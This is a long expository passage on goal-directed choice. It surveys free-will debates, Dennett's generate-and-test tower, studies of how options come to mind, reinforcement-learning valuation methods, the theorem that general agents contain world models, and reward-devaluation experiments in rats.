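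People find it hard to be unpredictable on purpose. When experimenters ask them for a random sequence of numbers, their sequences become more predictable if they are under time pressure or have to do a second demanding task at the same time, such as keeping track of a changing series of letters. Hills concludes that effortful conscious control helps to produce unpredictability. A more modest explanation is that people have habits, such as counting upwards, and need effort to notice and suppress them. Conscious control would then remove patterns without being the source of the randomness. In either case, the variety depends on the goal, since people are trying to be random only because they were asked to.

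### Could have done otherwise

Evidence like this leads Brembs to the bold conclusion that free will is a biological trait that animals have to different degrees, and that it rests on the brain's ability to produce different behaviour in the same circumstances. The leech is one of the best examples of this ability. When researchers remove its nervous system and repeatedly apply the same electrical stimulus, the isolated nervous system sometimes produces the pattern for swimming and sometimes the pattern for crawling. An unnoticed outside stimulus can't explain the difference, because there are no longer any sense organs for it to act on.

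An experiment with flies suggests that such variety doesn't just reflect differences between individuals, with some animals being swimmers and others crawlers. William Quinn and colleagues trained flies to avoid an odour, separated those that avoided it from those that didn't, and tested both groups again. Both groups split in the same proportions as before, so each fly seems to have had the same probability of avoiding the odour.

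But none of these experiments holds everything constant. A nervous system that has just produced swimming may be in a different state from one that hasn't, even if the next stimulus is identical. The results show that the environment doesn't fully determine what the animal does, but they can't show that the animal could have acted differently with exactly the same history and internal state. Brembs makes that stronger claim as well.

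The larger gap is that unpredictability alone serves no goal, as with the random chooser at the fork. Brembs accepts that being able to act differently is necessary but not sufficient for free will, and points out that nobody would blame a person for harm done by convulsions during an epileptic seizure. Serving a goal also requires something that favours some possible actions over others.

### Generate and test

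A small calculation shows how much difference a test makes. Suppose that one in ten of the actions a creature might come up with would solve its problem. If it comes up with 20 at random and performs one of them at random, it succeeds 10% of the time, which is no better than coming up with one. If it can recognise an action that would work, it succeeds as long as at least one of the 20 is good enough:

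$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

Variety without a test gains the creature nothing here, and a test without variety would leave it with a single candidate.

Bacteria have a very simple version of this. *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight run, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. If conditions are getting worse, it tumbles sooner. Imagine one that can only move along a line at speed $v$, with each tumble equally likely to point it either way. If its runs last $T_{\text{up}}$ on average when conditions are improving and $T_{\text{down}}$ when they are getting worse, its average speed towards better conditions is

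$$v\,\frac{T_{\text{up}}-T_{\text{down}}}{T_{\text{up}}+T_{\text{down}}}$$

If a bacterium swims for two seconds in good directions and one second in bad ones, its net progress is a third of its swimming speed. If the runs are equally long, it makes no net progress. New directions are equally random in both cases, so all of the progress comes from abandoning bad directions sooner. However, the bacterium has to try a direction to test it, and it inherits the standard it uses to judge that direction.

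Trial-and-error learning adds a lasting record of the results. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike put hungry cats in locked puzzle boxes with food outside. At first they tried many different actions, but with experience of a box they became more systematic and escaped faster. Thorndike's *law of effect* says that animals repeat actions that succeed and abandon those that fail. A cat still tests actions by performing them, so it has to make a mistake at least once to learn that the action fails.

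The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all adaptive processes involve variation and selection in this way, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar idea from the 1970s onwards. As Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, recounts, Dennett developed it into a "Tower of Generate and Test" with four kinds of creature:

| Creature | Where new behaviour comes from | What tests it |
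|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Genetic mutation | Survival and reproduction |
| Skinnerian | Actions the creature tries out | Reward and punishment |
| Popperian | Actions it considers internally | Predicted consequences |
| Gregorian | Also other individuals, especially through language | Also what others have already learned |

The names refer to Charles Darwin, the psychologist B. F. Skinner, the philosopher Karl Popper and the psychologist Richard Gregory. For goal-directed choice, the most important step is from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures. A Popperian creature can reject a bad action without performing it. Popper described this benefit by saying that our theories can "die in our stead".

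Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, calls all four categories deliberately oversimplified and describes creatures between the Skinnerian and Popperian kinds. In these creatures, a possible action immediately arouses a good or bad feeling, which they use to rank their options. Rats, for example, can learn to avoid a taste after it has made them ill just once. Dennett regards this association as a simple substitute for a model. It keeps a rat from repeating a dangerous mistake, but the rat is easy to trick because it doesn't understand what made it ill.

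### Godfrey-Smith's objection

In some of Dennett's discussions, a creature counts as Popperian if it uses information from its environment to filter which new actions it tries. Fish would easily qualify. Godfrey-Smith objects that this criterion is far too weak, because classical conditioning would meet it. Classical conditioning is learning that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. An animal might learn that a certain smell predicts a predator, and freeze when it notices the smell. Its experience then stops it from trying many other actions, but it never evaluates them. Godfrey-Smith argues that to internalise the test, a creature needs something inside it that assesses the consequences of its actions.

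The current-worth chooser at the fork meets this condition in a very small way. But it started with a table of what each path leads to, which an animal would have to acquire. Godfrey-Smith suspects that acquiring it may take causal reasoning. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. It could learn to expect fruit when it is windy. But to realise that it could shake the branch itself, it has to infer the result of an action it has never performed from an event it has observed.

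Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children the chance to learn how a puzzle box released its reward, and then to use that knowledge to get the reward in a new way. The children did this but the crows didn't, although the crows could learn from actions that were rewarded. This suggests that an animal can learn from consequences without being able to invent a useful intervention, though the crows' failure on one box is weak evidence about what they can do elsewhere.

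Godfrey-Smith also adds a level near the bottom of the tower for "Humean" creatures, which learn by classical conditioning, without generating and testing. Classical conditioning is extremely widespread, and even the worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, is capable of it. Trial-and-error learning is patchier, and the animals known to have it seem to be a subset of those capable of classical conditioning. But this comparison relies on a review of existing findings, so some animals that appear to lack trial-and-error learning may just not have been tested properly.

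The distinction between these two kinds of learning is controversial. Brembs has suggested that an animal rewarded for pressing a lever may simply learn that the experience of pressing predicts food, much as a bell does. Godfrey-Smith replies that this expectation would give the animal no reason to press. Something else has to make it press again, and in trial-and-error learning that is the reward. This is a good reason to distinguish the two kinds of learning, because a creature could predict a great deal without its predictions influencing which action it takes.

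Above the Skinnerian level, the tower turns into something more like a tree. Godfrey-Smith describes several separate ways for an animal to become more sophisticated:

- **Abstraction:** Bees trained to choose the larger of two objects can apply the rule to a new pair of sizes.
- **Causal reasoning:** An animal can work out that shaking the branch itself would bring down the fruit.
- **Imitation:** Tortoises and stingrays can copy others, despite not being known for their social lives.
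- **Mapping:** Honeybees find their way home after disruptions that should defeat simpler methods of navigation.

An animal can have some of these abilities and not others. The branches can also rejoin, so they don't strictly form a tree. Popperian creatures may draw on one or several branches, and Godfrey-Smith isn't certain that any animals besides humans are Popperian. It is therefore risky to infer that an animal weighs up actions before taking them just because it is clever in another way.

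### Two-stage accounts of free will

Several philosophers and scientists have used the same two-stage structure to explain free will. According to Brembs, William James was the first, and later versions came from Henri Poincaré, Arthur Compton, Popper, Dennett, Robert Kane and the neurobiologist Martin Heisenberg, among others. In the first stage, a process involving chance comes up with possible actions. In the second, the person's reasons, desires and character determine which one to carry out. The first stage provides the "free" and the second the "will". Popper compared this to evolution, in which mutations are random but natural selection isn't. Some of the relevant evidence comes from neurobiology, Heisenberg's field. Flies that see something ambiguous, for instance, switch between interpretations of it and can shift their attention from one part of the scene to another.

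Hills gives a more detailed account of how this could work in a brain, based on four capacities:

1. The agent has access to unpredictability when it is useful, as it is for exploring or for outwitting an opponent.
2. It can adjust how unpredictable it is to serve its goals, which have subgoals. Someone making coffee who finds there is no milk can keep the main goal and cast around for alternatives, such as going to the shop or drinking it black.
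3. It can deliberate by searching through its memories and knowledge for possible futures and comparing them.
4. It consciously constructs a sense of self as it does this, and that self takes part in generating and choosing the alternatives.

Only the first capacity is about variability itself. The second connects variability to a goal, and the third supplies the internal test that Godfrey-Smith asks for. The fourth is the most speculative. Hills argues for it partly by saying that anyone who imagines futures has to distinguish their imagined selves from their actual self, or they would confuse what they imagined with what happened. This shows that a creature needs to label simulations as simulations, but not obviously that it needs a conscious self to choose between them.

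A common objection to all two-stage accounts is that chance in the first stage gives the agent no extra control. Suppose two people with the same values and judgement both have a free evening. By chance, one of them thinks of visiting a sick friend, and goes. The other would have judged this the best thing to do, but doesn't think of it and stays in to watch a film. The difference between them is due only to luck. Each person's control comes from how they judge the ideas they get, and they would have just as much of it if a deterministic process had supplied the same ideas.

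Hills replies that people don't merely get lucky when a choice fits their identity, because they construct that identity while deliberating, and that healthy people always make the choice most consistent with it. But if deliberating creates the identity that the choice then fits, the person who stays in has also acted consistently, and the reply doesn't explain why missing the better idea wasn't bad luck. Hills argues more convincingly that the ideas come from the person's own memories and that effort affects how widely they search. This gives people some control over the first stage, but not over which idea turns up.

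Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, defend a more positive view of chance. They describe an artificial agent that deliberates by means of a random walk, a process in which each step is partly random, and argue that it can still behave flexibly and sensibly. They aim to show that free agency is possible in a world without determinism, and a working model is a reasonable way to do that. The model is a reply to people who think any randomness in deliberation would ruin agency, but not to the objection about control, because a computer's pseudo-random numbers, which are deterministic, would presumably serve the agent equally well. Chance does give the agent access to options that a fixed routine would miss. As Hills notes, an animal trying to explore or to escape an opponent only needs its randomness to be unpredictable in practice.

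### How options come to mind

Research on how people come up with options suggests that a good deal of sorting happens in the first stage, which two-stage accounts tend to treat as a source of raw material for the second. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that most experiments give people a set of options, whereas someone who has just missed a train has to come up with their own. They use "option" to mean a mental representation of an action that is a candidate for pursuing a goal, as distinct from an action that is actually open to the person. Someone can consider visiting a museum tomorrow without knowing that it will be closed, or fail to think of something they could easily do.

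Kalis and colleagues argue that these candidates usually come with an "evaluative load". People with an hour to spare think of things they might want to do, rather than listing everything that is physically possible, such as buying seven cans of tomatoes or buying eight. A candidate can be attractive because it is enjoyable or because it is useful, but it need not be both. Running ten kilometres in cold rain is unpleasant for most people but useful for getting fit. Even when someone has no explicit goal, their motives influence what occurs to them. Film listings in a newspaper might make one person think of going to the cinema, while someone who dislikes films would read past them.

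In a reply, *Option generation in decision-making research*, Kolodny (2013) agrees with much of this but complains that it defines option generation without explaining how it happens. Kolodny proposes a network of objects, places and actions, joined by links that represent how likely one is to lead to another. The agent generates an option by following a path through the network, with some randomness at each step, and values attached to points along the path help it choose. Kolodny also objects to excluding automatic actions, because researchers who assume that habits involve no option generation are unlikely to discover that the same process underlies habits and deliberate choices.

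Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, tested their proposal that people use one kind of value to generate options and another to choose between them. In this account, an option's general value determines whether it comes to mind. General value is a stored average of how good the option has been in the past, and looking it up takes almost no effort. People then choose from this short list based on each option's value in the present context, which takes longer to work out.

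A simulation shows why this would be efficient. An agent has 1,025 units of time and 1,000 possible actions. Working out the present value of one action takes 1 unit, and performing an action takes 25. If the agent evaluates every action, it can perform the best one once. If it relies on general value alone, it can act 41 times, but often badly. If it evaluates only the five actions with the highest general value, each round takes 30 units, so it can act 34 times and choose better each time than it would from general value alone. When general and present value were imperfectly correlated, the best number of actions to evaluate was between 2 and 12, depending on the strength of the correlation.

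Morris and colleagues tested whether people do this in nine studies, with 3,972 participants after exclusions. The options people like are usually also suitable, so the researchers created situations in which they weren't. In the first study, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Then they listed everything that had come to mind, including ideas they had quickly rejected, and rated how much they liked each food in general and how well it suited the restrictions.

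| Foods rated above the midpoint | All that came to mind | Finally chosen |
|---|---|---|
| For general liking | 66% | About the same |
| For suitability after surgery | 49% | 85% |

General liking strongly predicted which foods came to mind, and suitability had a smaller effect. Suitability was the main influence on the final choice. In another version, people also rated how often they ate each food. Liking still predicted what came to mind better than eating frequency did, so the result wasn't just that familiar foods are easier to remember.

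These studies depend on people remembering their own thoughts accurately, and on researchers guessing which foods never came to mind. The next three studies avoided the second problem by using the months of the year. People first learned how many points each month was worth, from 1 to 12, by making 132 choices between pairs of months. They then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, and the researchers told them that the points no longer mattered. Months that had been worth more were still more likely to come to mind, but the points had no detectable effect on which month people finally chose.

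The effect of the points was small. In the first of these studies, the odds of thinking of the highest-scoring month were about 1.4 times those of the lowest, based on the fitted trend. People also tended somewhat to think of the very worst months. In a much larger follow-up with 1,787 people, the effect appeared when the months had earned points but not when they had lost them. So these studies support the basic idea but leave open whether it applies to outcomes that people have learned to avoid.

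The hardest test reversed the goal by asking 387 people to name either the dinner they would most want or the one they would least want. Those looking for a bad dinner were over six times as likely to think of a food they liked as those looking for a good dinner were to think of one they disliked. This may be partly because people know more foods that they like. A version with months avoids that problem and gave a result in the same direction. That result combined two datasets, only one of which was significant by itself, and Morris and colleagues call it preliminary.

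The pattern resembles two of the choosers at the fork working together. Options come to mind largely as the stored-value chooser would rank them, and people then choose among them as the current-worth chooser would. Generating options is therefore already partly selective, but the selection depends mostly on what was good in the past and only a little on the present goal. Habits can thus influence even careful decisions. Someone recovering from dental surgery may correctly evaluate every dinner they think of and still miss the most suitable one, because they have never liked it enough for it to come to mind.

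## Mathematical results on what a goal-directed chooser must store

Someone choosing a dinner after dental surgery can judge each idea by its immediate result. But many actions are useful only because of what they lead to later, so the chooser has to store something that connects a first step with a distant outcome. *Reinforcement learning*, the mathematical study of choosing actions that earn reward over time, offers several ways to do this, which differ in how much storage they need and which changes they can handle.

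### Three ways to value an action

Reinforcement learning describes a problem using *states*, the situations a chooser can be in, and *actions*, the options it has in each state. The *transition probability* $P(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The *reward* $R(s')$ is what arriving in $s'$ is worth. The *value* $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the chooser can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In this total, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

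A rat at the start of a small maze can go left into hall A or right into hall B. Hall A has doors to rooms 1 and 2, and hall B has doors to rooms 3 and 4. Room 1 holds cheese worth 10 to the rat, room 3 holds nuts worth 6, and the other rooms are empty. The rat has explored the whole maze and now always goes from hall A to room 1 and from hall B to room 3. With $\gamma=1$, going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 6.

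The simplest method is to store a value for each action and correct it with experience. After each step, the rat compares the stored value with the reward it has just received plus the stored value of its next action, $a'$. The difference, $\delta$, is the *prediction error*, and the rat adjusts the stored value by a fraction $\alpha$ of it:

$$\delta=R(s')+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\delta$$

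If all values start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the first trip to the cheese raises the value of the door to room 1 from 0 to 1 but leaves the value of going left at 0. The second trip raises the value of going left to 0.1. The reward affects choices one step further back with each trip, and the values change only when the rat walks the route.

Forward search stores the transition probabilities and rewards instead, and works out values when the rat has to choose:

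$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\left[R(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

The $Q$ on the right is the value of the best action in the next state. The rat calculates it with the same formula, and repeats the calculation for each later state up to the end of the maze.

The third method, which Peter Dayan introduced, is the *successor representation*. For each action, it stores how often the rat can expect to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits discounted. If $M(s,a,s')$ is that number, then

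$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M(s,a,s')R(s')$$

For going left at the start, $M$ is 1 for hall A, 1 for room 1 and 0 for everywhere else, which gives a value of 10. The rat can learn these numbers through prediction errors too, by predicting visits where the first method predicts reward. *Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. Let $T$ be the table of one-step transition probabilities under the rat's current habits and $\mathbf r$ the list of rewards. The values of all the states, counting the reward in each state itself, are

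$$\mathbf V=\mathbf r+\gamma T\mathbf r+\gamma^2T^2\mathbf r+\dots=(I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\dots)\,\mathbf r$$

The bracket contains no rewards, so the rat can keep it and multiply it by today's rewards. At the fork in the path, where each choice has only one step, $M$ and $P$ are the same numbers, so the current-worth chooser's table is both an internal model and a successor representation.

In the maze they come apart. Suppose one thing changes, and an experimenter puts the rat directly into the part of the maze that has changed. The rat learns about the change there but doesn't walk to it from the start. Back at the start, the three methods give these values for going left and going right:

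| Change | Stored values | Successor representation | Forward search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese is now worth only 1 | 10 and 6: left | 1 and 6: right | 1 and 6: right |
| The door to room 1 no longer opens | 10 and 6: left | 10 and 6: left | 0 and 6: right |
| Food worth 20 appears in room 4 | 10 and 6: left | 10 and 6: left | 10 and 20: right |

Going right is best in all three cases, and only forward search always chooses it. The successor representation gives the right choice when the cheese changes because it uses current rewards. It fails with the door because its entry for going left still predicts a visit to room 1. It fails with the new food because its entry for going right predicts that the rat will turn into room 3, as it always has.

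In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern when they simulated larger mazes. They report that no parameter settings let a method pass a test it had failed. They also tried two hybrids. One stores where each single step leads and recalculates $M$ before every choice. It passes the blocked-path test but still misses the new food, because it calculates $M$ as if its old pattern of choices will continue. The other replays remembered steps between choices and updates $M$ as if it had taken the best action each time. With enough replay (they used 10,000 samples), it passes all three tests.

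So a creature that adapts to all these changes may not be searching when it chooses, since it could have done the computation earlier, while resting. An experiment that changes only the value of a reward shows even less about how the creature chooses, because the basic successor representation can also adapt to that change.

A successor representation also depends on how the animal moved while learning. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated *latent learning*, in which an animal explores without reward and uses what it has learned once a reward appears. Agents whose exploration ended at the future reward site learned faster than those that explored at random, were led to the wrong place or did not explore at all. Rats showed a similar pattern in a water-maze study by Sutherland and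 Linggard. Those with earlier experience of the correct platform location learned fastest, while those with experience of a wrong location were slower than newcomers at first but soon overtook them. These results fit a successor representation, though a rat with a one-step model would also know most about the places it had visited.

### The cost of storing and searching

In a grid of 100 squares with four moves from each, a table that stores a value for each move has 400 numbers. *Model-based spatial navigation in the hippocampus-ventral striatum circuit* points out that such a table serves a single goal, and that adding goals greatly increases learning time. Fifty goals would need 20,000 numbers. If a move from a given square always has the same result, an internal model needs only 400 entries for where the moves lead, whatever the goal, plus a record of what each square is worth. A successor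 representation needs 10,000 entries, one for each pair of squares, or 40,000 if it treats the moves separately.

The internal model saves storage but requires more computation when choosing. With $b$ options at each of $d$ steps, there are $b^d$ paths to compare. In chess, each player has about 30 possible moves per turn (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012, *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*). Looking ahead two moves for each player means comparing $30^4=810{,}000$ sequences, and three moves each means 729 million. Chance adds more branches. If each step offers two actions and each action has two possible results, three steps produce 64 branches, compared with 8 if the results are certain.

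A chooser can avoid repeating work by storing partial results. If two paths reach the same state with the same number of moves left, the best way to continue is the same for both, so the chooser can work it out once and reuse it. Huys and colleagues' experiment had six states with two moves from each. For a sequence of eight moves, checking every branch separately means evaluating 510 moves, whereas reusing results takes at most 96. For 20 moves, the figures are about 2.1 million and 240. Storing results is practical with six states, but chess has far too many positions for a player to store a result for each.

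*Pruning* means dropping a branch of possible moves before reaching its end. Huys and colleagues asked people to plan two to eight moves, each of which won or lost points. According to *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, people had 4 to 256 possible sequences to choose from. They tended to stop considering a sequence as soon as it included a large loss. In one example with three moves, this rule nearly halves the work and still finds one of the two best sequences.

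Huys and colleagues set the large loss at 140, 100 or 70 points for different groups. At 140, pruning didn't lower the best possible score, because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. In the other groups the loss was often worth accepting for the sake of a later gain, but people kept pruning. They could accept it in a short sequence but tended to miss the same opportunity when it came later in a longer one. A model that searched every branch predicted 77% of choices. The best model, which added pruning and an attraction to states that had usually been rewarding, predicted 91%. The researchers also tested whether people used stored values in place of the branches they had cut, but adding this didn't improve the model enough to justify the extra complexity.

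People in this task therefore searched forwards, but an automatic reaction to losses determined where they stopped. Someone who misses the best option may still have an internal model, because they may never have reached the relevant part of it. Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025) observe in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* that researchers know less about how people prune when actions have uncertain results.

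### A theorem about flexible choosers

None of this rules out a cleverer method that does without information about consequences, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is flexible enough must have a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that an intelligent agent can respond to what it perceives without building a model, because the world is its own best model.

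The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The world's transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always knows which state it is in and never chooses at random. Its goals are built from subgoals to reach or do something now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can be a single sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot must either complete the steps of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

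The agent must also be competent: for every goal up to depth $n$, its probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, where $\delta$ is its failure rate (unrelated to the prediction error above). If a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. This guarantee is called a *regret bound* because it limits how much worse the agent does than a perfect one.

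Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can see which actions such an agent takes for different goals can work out an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability. For any $n$ above 1, the error is at most

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a true probability of 0.8, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.9$ |
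|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as a perfect one on deep enough goals must still encode accurate information about the world. But even a perfect agent might treat a rare event as impossible. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself.

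In the proof, an outsider gives the agent either-or goals and watches what it does first. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.8, and the outsider wants to discover this number from the agent's behaviour. The outsider sets a goal that involves 20 pulls. The agent must either press a button first and then see the hatch open at most $k$ times, or ring a bell first and then see it open more than $k$ times. Its first action shows which alternative it is pursuing.

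If $k$ is 15, the hatch opens more than 15 times with probability 0.63, so a perfect agent rings the bell. If $k$ is 16, the hatch opens at most 16 times with probability 0.59, so the agent presses the button. The outsider sees the switch at 16, subtracts a half and divides by 20 to get an estimate of 0.775. A less competent agent with $\delta=0.5$ might first press the button at 15, 16 or 17, so the estimate could be 0.725, 0.775 or 0.825. More pulls give a finer estimate, and repeating the procedure for every action and outcome recovers the table of transition probabilities.

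Researchers had sought a similar conclusion before. The *good regulator theorem* of 1970 supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it establishes only that the controller's policy is deterministic, which could be true of a controller that does the same thing in every state. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain rules of rationality behaves as if they were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs, but those beliefs could be false. The new theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds.

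Richens and colleagues also tried their method on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They used goals of different depths and trained each agent on 500 to 10,000 random steps. At the greatest depth, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least trained agents to 0.031 for the most trained. The method worked even though every agent failed some goals completely, which broke the theorem's assumption. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's behaviour. It doesn't test whether agents of other designs acquire a model, because the researchers built these agents to learn one and plan with it.

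### Immediate goals, random choices and partial knowledge

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent only has to bring about a state with its very next action, even a perfect agent's choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. An agent choosing between two paths only needs to know which is more likely to lead to food, so it would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.6 or 0.3 and 0.1.

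This depends on the goals being all-or-nothing. The current-worth chooser also looks only one step ahead, but it weighs food against water by what each is worth. If food's worth falls while water's stays at 1, the two paths become equally good when food is worth 0.75. An outsider who finds this value can infer that food on the left is a third more likely than water on the right. Choices between outcomes of different worth can therefore reveal relative probabilities without long sequences of subgoals.

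*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the button and the bell would do at least half as well as a perfect agent while revealing nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. With a true probability of 0.8, a failure rate of 0.2 and goals of depth 101, the error could be as large as 0.11, compared with 0.06 for an agent that never chooses at random.

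Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. The original goals cover every order in which the hatch could open or stay shut, but the outsider can offer a choice between a run of openings and a run of failures. If the hatch opens with probability 0.8, a perfect agent will bet on seven openings in a row over a single failure (0.210 against 0.200), but not on eight (0.168). From those two choices, the outsider can infer that the probability is between about 0.80 and 0.81.

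The theorem still holds when the agent can't fully observe its state, but Cifuentes explains why this result is limited. For the goals in the proof, the agent can wander at random after its first action, because it has unlimited time and will eventually come across the lever again. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need the true probabilities. In a world where every state looks the same, for example, its choices would make no difference to what it observed.

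No realistic agent is competent at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect agent's policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the goal, its failure rate will exceed any fixed limit once goals are deep enough. For example, if an agent does one stage of a task 90% as well as possible and has to repeat it 22 times, its overall chance of success is only about a tenth of the best possible.

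Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. If an agent does well on the goals for a transition, its behaviour must accurately reflect that transition's probability, even if it is wrong about the rest of the world. In a maze with 625 states, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions that had passed the test. It often got stuck in loops when the task involved a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. But to decide which transitions pass, the tester must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. A failure also doesn't show whether the agent's model is wrong or it is planning badly.

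### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem shows a model is encoded in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In the lever example, the outsider has 21 versions of the goal, one for each $k$ from 0 to 20. An agent could carry a list that says "bell" for 0 to 15 and "button" for 16 to 20, and otherwise keep going back to the lever and pulling it. It would do perfectly on these goals, and an outsider could work out the hatch's probability from the point where the list changes. But the agent doesn't compare consequences, and it may be unable to use the information for any other goal.

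Whether that list counts as an internal model depends on the definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that "world model" covers many different things, and that even a policy can be seen as containing one implicitly. If an internal model is information that can be used to predict actions not yet taken, the list doesn't give its owner one, although the outsider can build one from it. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent learned the information or whether a designer or natural selection put it there.

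An agent that handled every possible goal could hardly rely on such lists. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially), which strengthens Adlam and colleagues' case against lookup tables. The agent could instead use forward search, or a successor representation that it updates through replay. It wouldn't need a separate part of its mind for planning. Nor would it need to imagine scenes, because the theorem recovers a table of probabilities.

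The theorem also doesn't cover goal maintenance. Formally, the agent's policy takes the goal as an input every time the agent acts, so the agent never has to remember it. In the lever task, the agent doesn't even have to count how often the hatch has opened, since it does the same thing after every pull.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with a single fixed goal. A rat that only wanted the cheese could run the maze perfectly by going left and then taking the door to room 1, without storing anything about what lies beyond hall B. Real animals have more than one goal, but the theorem applies to them only if they are good enough at achieving a wide range of multi-step goals, and mathematics can't settle whether they are.

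## Reward-devaluation experiments on goals and habits

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing because it wants the food, or because pressing has been rewarded in that box before. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and colleagues set two conditions for calling such an action goal-directed. It must depend on how much the animal values the outcome now, and on the animal's knowledge that the action produces the outcome. Experimenters test the first condition with outcome devaluation and the second with *contingency degradation*, which weakens the link between the action and the outcome.

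### From training to the choice test

In *The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning*, Bradfield, Hart and Balleine (2013) describe experiments by Corbit and colleagues that used both methods. During training, rats pressed two levers, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. The experimenters then gave each rat as much as it wanted of one reward. Finally, the rat could press either lever, but neither delivered anything. Rats with undamaged brains pressed more on the lever that had earned the reward they hadn't filled up on.

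The second lever is there because a full rat may be sleepy or less interested in pressing anything. Either would reduce pressing on both levers, so neither can explain a preference for one.

The choice test has to be unrewarded because the rat could otherwise learn from new results, as the stored-value chooser at the fork eventually did. For example, Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2016), in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, mention that rats with damage to the taste region of the insular cortex show no effect of devaluation in an unrewarded test, but do show one if the food arrives. But animals gradually stop pressing when no food comes, so the tests are short, often about ten minutes.

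For contingency degradation, the relevant quantity is how much an action $a$ raises the probability of a reward $r$. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the standard formula:

$$\Delta P=P(r\mid a)-P(r\mid \text{not } a)$$

If a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.05 in each second when it presses, and never otherwise, $\Delta P$ is 0.05. If the experimenters start delivering free pellets with the same probability in the seconds when it doesn't press, $\Delta P$ falls to 0. Pressing produces a pellet as often as before, but it no longer makes a pellet more likely than not pressing does. When Corbit and colleagues gave rats one of their two rewards for free in this way, the rats pressed the lever for that reward less and kept pressing the other.

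Degradation is weaker evidence than devaluation because the rat experiences the change. A chooser that relies on stored values, including one for waiting, could learn that waiting now brings as much reward as acting.

Devaluation results can also be misread. A rat might press a lever less simply because the lever reminds it of a food it no longer wants, which may make the lever less attractive. Dickinson, Campos and colleagues (1996), in *Bidirectional Instrumental Conditioning*, ruled out this explanation by giving rats a single pole to push left for one food and right for another. After the researchers devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Both actions used the same pole, so the pole's attractiveness can't explain the difference.

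The pole experiment doesn't show that rats consider each action in turn. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, distinguish two routes to a choice. An animal can think of a goal and recall the action that achieved it before, or it can start from the possible actions and evaluate their consequences. They argue that the second route matters most when animals choose according to current needs. But Mannella and colleagues' computer model of the rat brain reproduces several devaluation results by the first route. In the model, seeing the levers recalls the foods, the foods compete according to their current value, and the winner triggers the action that earns it, so the choice still depends on a goal.

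### How practice changes the result

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments with a single lever. Hungry rats pressed it for one food and received another food for free. The experimenters then made one group averse to the food it had worked for and a control group averse to the free food. Experimenters usually create such aversions by injecting lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. In the unrewarded test, the first group pressed less than the control group. The two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference.

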